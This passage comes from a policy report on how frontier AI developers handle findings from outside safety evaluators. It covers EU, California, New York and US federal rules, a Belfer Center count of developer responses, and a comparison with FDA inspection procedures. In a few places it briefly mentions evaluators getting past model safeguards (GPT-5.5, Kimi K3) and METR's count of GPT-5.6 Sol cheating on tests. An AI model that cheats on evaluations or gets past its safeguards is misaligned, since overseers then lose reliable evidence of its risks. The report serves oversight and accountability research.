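The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office. It must include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why there were none. Including a report doesn't mean the developer endorses it, so the Model Report could contain both the biology panel's conclusion and the developer's contrary claim. The code doesn't require a point-by-point reply, but the developer must justify its decision to accept the remaining risk, which would be hard to do without addressing the panel's conclusion. The public may see only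 a summary of the Model Report.

OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its framework under the code. In it, the company writes that it "may" use independent evaluators, so a reader would hardly guess that outside evaluation is the code's default. The wording doesn't release OpenAI from the code, and a summary can leave out detail. OpenAI is also still in the early stages of assessing harmful manipulation, one of the risks the code covers. It thinks monitoring after release often suits that risk better than testing beforehand, which would leave outside evaluators little to check before launch.

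The same document has a more useful provision for late findings. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", it will carry out a new assessment and update the report as appropriate. A credible panel could supply those grounds even after release, though OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it had.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and require access to a model so that it, or independent experts it appoints, can test it. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

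The AI Office does not license models, so the developer in the invented case could submit its report and launch without waiting for approval. The office would then have to notice the panel's finding, investigate and act. The Act's own panel of independent scientists can speed this up by sending the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The threat of withdrawal might make a developer cautious before launch, but the power mainly applies after release, and withdrawing a model is of little use if anyone can download the weights.

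### State laws require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, which must include how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

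The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. A developer can comply by disclosing that none took part. If outside evaluators did take part, the developer must disclose their involvement but not necessarily their report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. It mainly produces information for later laws. The study considers SB 53 a critical first step and argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

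SB 53 gives company promises some legal force, since a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to commission an outside biology evaluation before every release would clearly breach its framework by skipping one, while a company that says only that it "may solicit" outside input could skip every evaluation and still comply. SB 53 therefore gives company lawyers a reason to remove firm commitments, even ones that safety staff might want to keep.

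For the invented case, the ban on false statements matters more. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If it had the panel's report and still announced that all the evidence put the model below the threshold, California's attorney general could take it to court. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that openly disagreed with the panel and gave reasons would probably be safe. The developer would likely write "our assessment is that the model is below the threshold" instead of "the model is below the threshold", but the ban gives nobody the power to delay the launch.

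California's definition of a catastrophe might include risks that a company's own thresholds leave out. OpenAI's legal framework covers the law's standard of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while its Preparedness Framework addresses harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A panel could therefore find a risk that matters under the law without showing that the model has crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds.

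New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It relies on published frameworks and incident reports, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi lists Illinois as taking a similar approach.

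Possible fines are much larger in the EU than in these states. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, an EU fine of 3% would be $300 million, or 100 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

### Federal tests are voluntary and secret

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model meets a secret standard, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can decline to take part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its deadline in early August and was discussing the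 next steps.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, before subtracting holidays, so a full period would roughly match the EU's figure, but "up to" sets a maximum rather than a minimum. Government testers can use classified knowledge of real attacks, which a private panel lacks, but secrecy limits what anyone else can learn. A developer could hardly publish a detailed answer to a classified finding, and outside researchers couldn't check the finding or the answer.

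The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal would separate the people who write the test from those who apply it, but it would add time and cost, and the centres would still depend on the government.

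The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. Early access to a model is valuable even apart from testing, because a company that gets the model before its competitors can repair its own systems first.

The order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the hypothetical biology finding. If the panel had found that the model could break into well-defended networks, the NSA might designate the model and ask for early access, but the order gives the agency no power to forbid the release. The US government has other powers outside this testing process, and in June it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models.

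Which government tests first is also in dispute, after a request in September 2026 that US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. One reason for that order is security, since an American company's unreleased model may reveal hacking methods that the US government wants to keep secret. But if a developer has four weeks before launch and US agencies take all 30 days, AISI has no time left to test. Testing in parallel would avoid this, and the two governments have already worked together on Kimi K3. AISI has no legal right to insist, however, and Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it in September 2026.

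### Three bills that could block a release

According to a December 2026 article in Transformer, three major proposals from members of Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Testing | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
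| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The biology panel would have the most influence under the MONITOR Act, because the developer couldn't launch the model until the regulator approved it. A credible report that the model was above the threshold would give the regulator a reason to withhold approval, which the developer would have to overcome. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could launch unless the regulator blocked the model. Without binding standards, the regulator and developer might argue over what counts as dangerous, and having three weeks before launch would favour the developer.

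Under the SAFE AI Act, the disagreement might surface earlier, since an evaluator inside the company could see the developer's own biology results months before a launch date was set. The act would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, so ignoring a warning could become expensive. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months, so the first models tested under such a law would probably be at least a generation beyond today's.

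## The Belfer Center study of whether companies act on findings

Few rules oblige developers to act on outside findings, so the effect of most evaluations depends on what developers choose to do. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler searched the public record for signs that developers had acted on such findings. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School, published their results on November 18, 2026, in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

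### From 449 reports to 25 documented responses

The authors collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in stages:

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
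| Adverse findings that could be tracked | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with no adequate company response on record | 154 | 86% |

Each of the 211 findings had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard. The study used the developers' own safety frameworks to judge hazards, so companies can't easily object that it applied an outside standard. The criteria for significant risk were also set in advance.

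To count, a company response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and it had to be proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the outside finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had such a response.

The study also found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 trackable findings, or 19%. Only one of these cases involved binding action.

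### How the definition sorts real cases

The study's definition covers changes to safeguards and access. It leaves out a developer that only rewords a claim or changes a threshold decision. Read literally, it also leaves out a developer that investigates a finding and shows it to be wrong. Five well-documented cases show where the line falls, whether or not they were among the 179:

| Outside finding | What the developer did | Would it count as a response? |
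|---|---|---|
| UK AISI got past GPT-5.5's cyber protections | OpenAI made several updates to them | Probably |
| Experts warned that ChatGPT Agent could help other experts with known biological threats | OpenAI added protections before launch | Probably |
| GPT-4's expert panel identified new risks | OpenAI credited the panel in general, without tracing particular changes to particular findings | No |
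| Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated company network | Moonshot removed hacking material from the next model's training data | Only if Moonshot credited the government testers |
| METR found that Anthropic's staff survey couldn't support a claim of very low risk | METR expected two corrections to the wording | No |

The METR case shows that a missing response isn't always a failure. METR agreed that the risk was very low, so its criticism was a reason to improve the evidence but not to add a safeguard. The Kimi case is more worrying because, even if Moonshot was reacting to the government test, its change didn't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

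### What the count can miss

Evaluators often show a developer their findings before publication, and the developer sometimes fixes the problem without announcing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which sets out options for evaluators working inside companies, assumes this kind of early sharing. One of its options is to disclose that a review took place but not what it found, and another is to disclose nothing. Under either option, researchers who rely on public reports would not see the problem or the fix.

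*Unmitigated?* (2026), a parallel study of how the world's largest companies handle AI risks, has the same weakness. It acknowledges that relying on public documents probably led it to underestimate what companies do. It suggests interviewing companies and using incident reports and enforcement actions as independent evidence. Both methods would also help test the Belfer Center's figure.

Developers disclose other fixes without crediting anyone. A developer may describe a repaired jailbreak vaguely so that attackers can't learn from it. Several teams may also have reported the same weakness, or the developer's own staff may have found it first. In these cases the study would record no response even if the finding had its full effect.

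A finding may also become out of date when a new model replaces the one tested. *Audit Cards*, which Casper co-wrote, recommends that evaluators state when their findings will become obsolete, for example after substantial further training. A developer about to withdraw a model has little reason to repair it. But developers often build the next model with much the same methods, so it may have the same weakness, and only another test would show whether it does.

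By a rough calculation, the true response rate would reach one half only if developers had dealt with 65 of the 154 findings, or 42%, without saying so or without giving credit. Obsolete findings make less difference: if 50 of the 154 concerned models that developers had since withdrawn, excluding them would raise the response rate only from 14% to 19%.

The result also depends on the authors' judgement, since two careful readers could disagree about whether a new filter is proportionate to a risk. Casper came to the subject with a view, as one of the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for rigorous outside assessment of AI companies. Setting the criteria in advance limits the influence of such views, though someone still has to apply the criteria to each case.

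The count of 25 could also be too high as a measure of working fixes, at least among those on public record. The definition requires a company to document a mitigation, but not to show that it works. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 would probably count, although AISI never managed to check the final version.

The Belfer Center study cautiously concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers respond to findings consistently, in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. Its data can't establish that developers ignored 86% of serious findings. But outsiders, including the next team to test the same company's models, can't tell which of the 154 problems still exist.

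### Changes that developers credit to outsiders

Developers describe outside testing as more useful than these figures suggest. OpenAI says it helps validate safety claims and protects against blind spots, and its system cards contain examples of changes made after such testing.

In the card for ChatGPT Agent, for instance, OpenAI confirms that it reviewed the 16 submissions in which biologists had exceeded its internal risk limits. But it doesn't disclose how many of them led to a repair and how many it decided to allow. Nobody outside the company can check the decisions to allow content.

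Casper and colleagues started from reports that outsiders had published, so their sample can miss results like the biologists', which appeared in OpenAI's own document. Testers whom a developer recruits before launch are probably the most likely to get a problem fixed quickly, but many of them never publish a report. The study may therefore under-represent the cases in which outside testing works best. System cards have the opposite bias, because the developer decides which findings to mention.

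Most of the developers' examples concern safeguards, which are easier to repair than a mistaken estimate of what a model can do. Acting on a higher estimate may mean delaying a launch, and none of the examples includes such a delay.

### What follows an adverse finding in other industries

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The Belfer Center study similarly compares the accountability structures of AI evaluators with those of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

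These arrangements vary widely among American regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall of dangerous food if the company refuses to recall it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the plan to place evaluators inside AI companies borrows from this model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body under government supervision, can fine brokers or bar them from the business. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

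Drug manufacturing has one of the clearest procedures for dealing with an adverse finding. Suppose FDA inspectors discover that a factory has been deleting the results of failed purity tests:

| Step | Drug factory in the United States | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Inspectors give the company a list of the problems they saw | Evaluators write a report, if the developer gave them access |
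| Response | The company can answer before the FDA decides whether to send a formal warning | Usually optional |
| Deadline | 15 working days, and normally another 15 after a warning letter | Usually none |
| Remedy | The company sets out its corrections and when it will finish them | The developer chooses whether to act, and how |
| Verification | The FDA reviews the evidence and can inspect the factory again | Evaluators retest if the developer lets them |
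| Follow-up | The FDA closes the case, or seeks a court order to seize products or stop production | Nobody keeps a public list of unresolved findings |

A company isn't strictly required to send the first reply, and a warning letter isn't a court order. Companies answer because the FDA can go to court and delay approval of other drugs from the same factory. Without those powers, companies would have much less reason to meet the deadlines.

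Under a procedure like this, AISI's finding that it could defeat GPT-5.5's protections would have stayed open until AISI or someone else had tested the final version, and the configuration problem would have delayed closing it. Without such a procedure, OpenAI could release the model with the repair unchecked.

AI evaluation includes the first step and, when developers cooperate, parts of the others. It mostly lacks a deadline, a guaranteed retest and a record of what remains unresolved. Existing laws fill little of this gap, though MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Illinois will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

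*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a sequence that would supply several of the missing steps. After receiving the final findings, a company would have a defined opportunity to correct the problem or dispute the finding with reasons. It would document what it did and send its justification to both the evaluator and a body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system and check that the repair had not caused related problems. The overseer would get the full report, including confidential material, so that a company could protect its secrets without being the only judge of its own response.

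### Is AI testing too immature for such duties?

A drug inspector compares a factory's records with written manufacturing rules, but AI evaluators have no rules as settled. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside testing as a young field with no technical standards and inconsistent results in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds no stable scientific consensus, and reports that most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose models and cover narrower systems.

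Evaluators' reports can also be hard to act on. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. A developer that receives such a report may be unable to tell whether a surprising result reflects the model or the test.

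METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what could go wrong with a strict duty to act on findings, because the result depended on how METR counted cheating. A law that forced OpenAI to act on the highest figure could have burdened the company heavily because of a scoring rule. Formal duties could also shield companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people, and a developer that had passed a weak assessment could use it as a defence after an accident.

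These are good reasons against making every finding binding, but they don't justify letting developers stay silent. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents but can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, however, the law requires a written answer within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse, and must give reasons for a refusal. OpenAI could have met a similar duty for Sol by explaining why it thought the highest figure was wrong.

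The deadline would have to be shorter for AI. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after 73 days, so a 90-day limit could expire after the model was out of date.

The immaturity of the science is also a weaker excuse for not acting on some findings than on others. A working jailbreak is easy to demonstrate, and the developer can repeat it without first settling how to measure a time horizon. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which experts lack consensus from those where the right practice seems clear but companies haven't carried it out. More research would do little for the second kind. Developers also rely on the same young science when they decide that a model is safe enough to release, so it seems odd to dismiss the tests when an outsider reports bad news.

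A duty to respond would still need a rule about whose findings qualify. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of the science. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators inside AI companies should have full editorial control and no other significant business with those companies. It also asks companies to let evaluators share where their conclusions differ from those of staff. Bak-Coleman replies that many of the forum's members have close ties to the industry and to effective altruist charities. If either developers or evaluators wrote the rule, the other group would have good reason to distrust it.

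A duty to respond looks manageable, since the 179 significant findings came out over 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. The duty would probably attract more reports, some of them weak, but a developer could answer a weak one by briefly explaining what was wrong with it.
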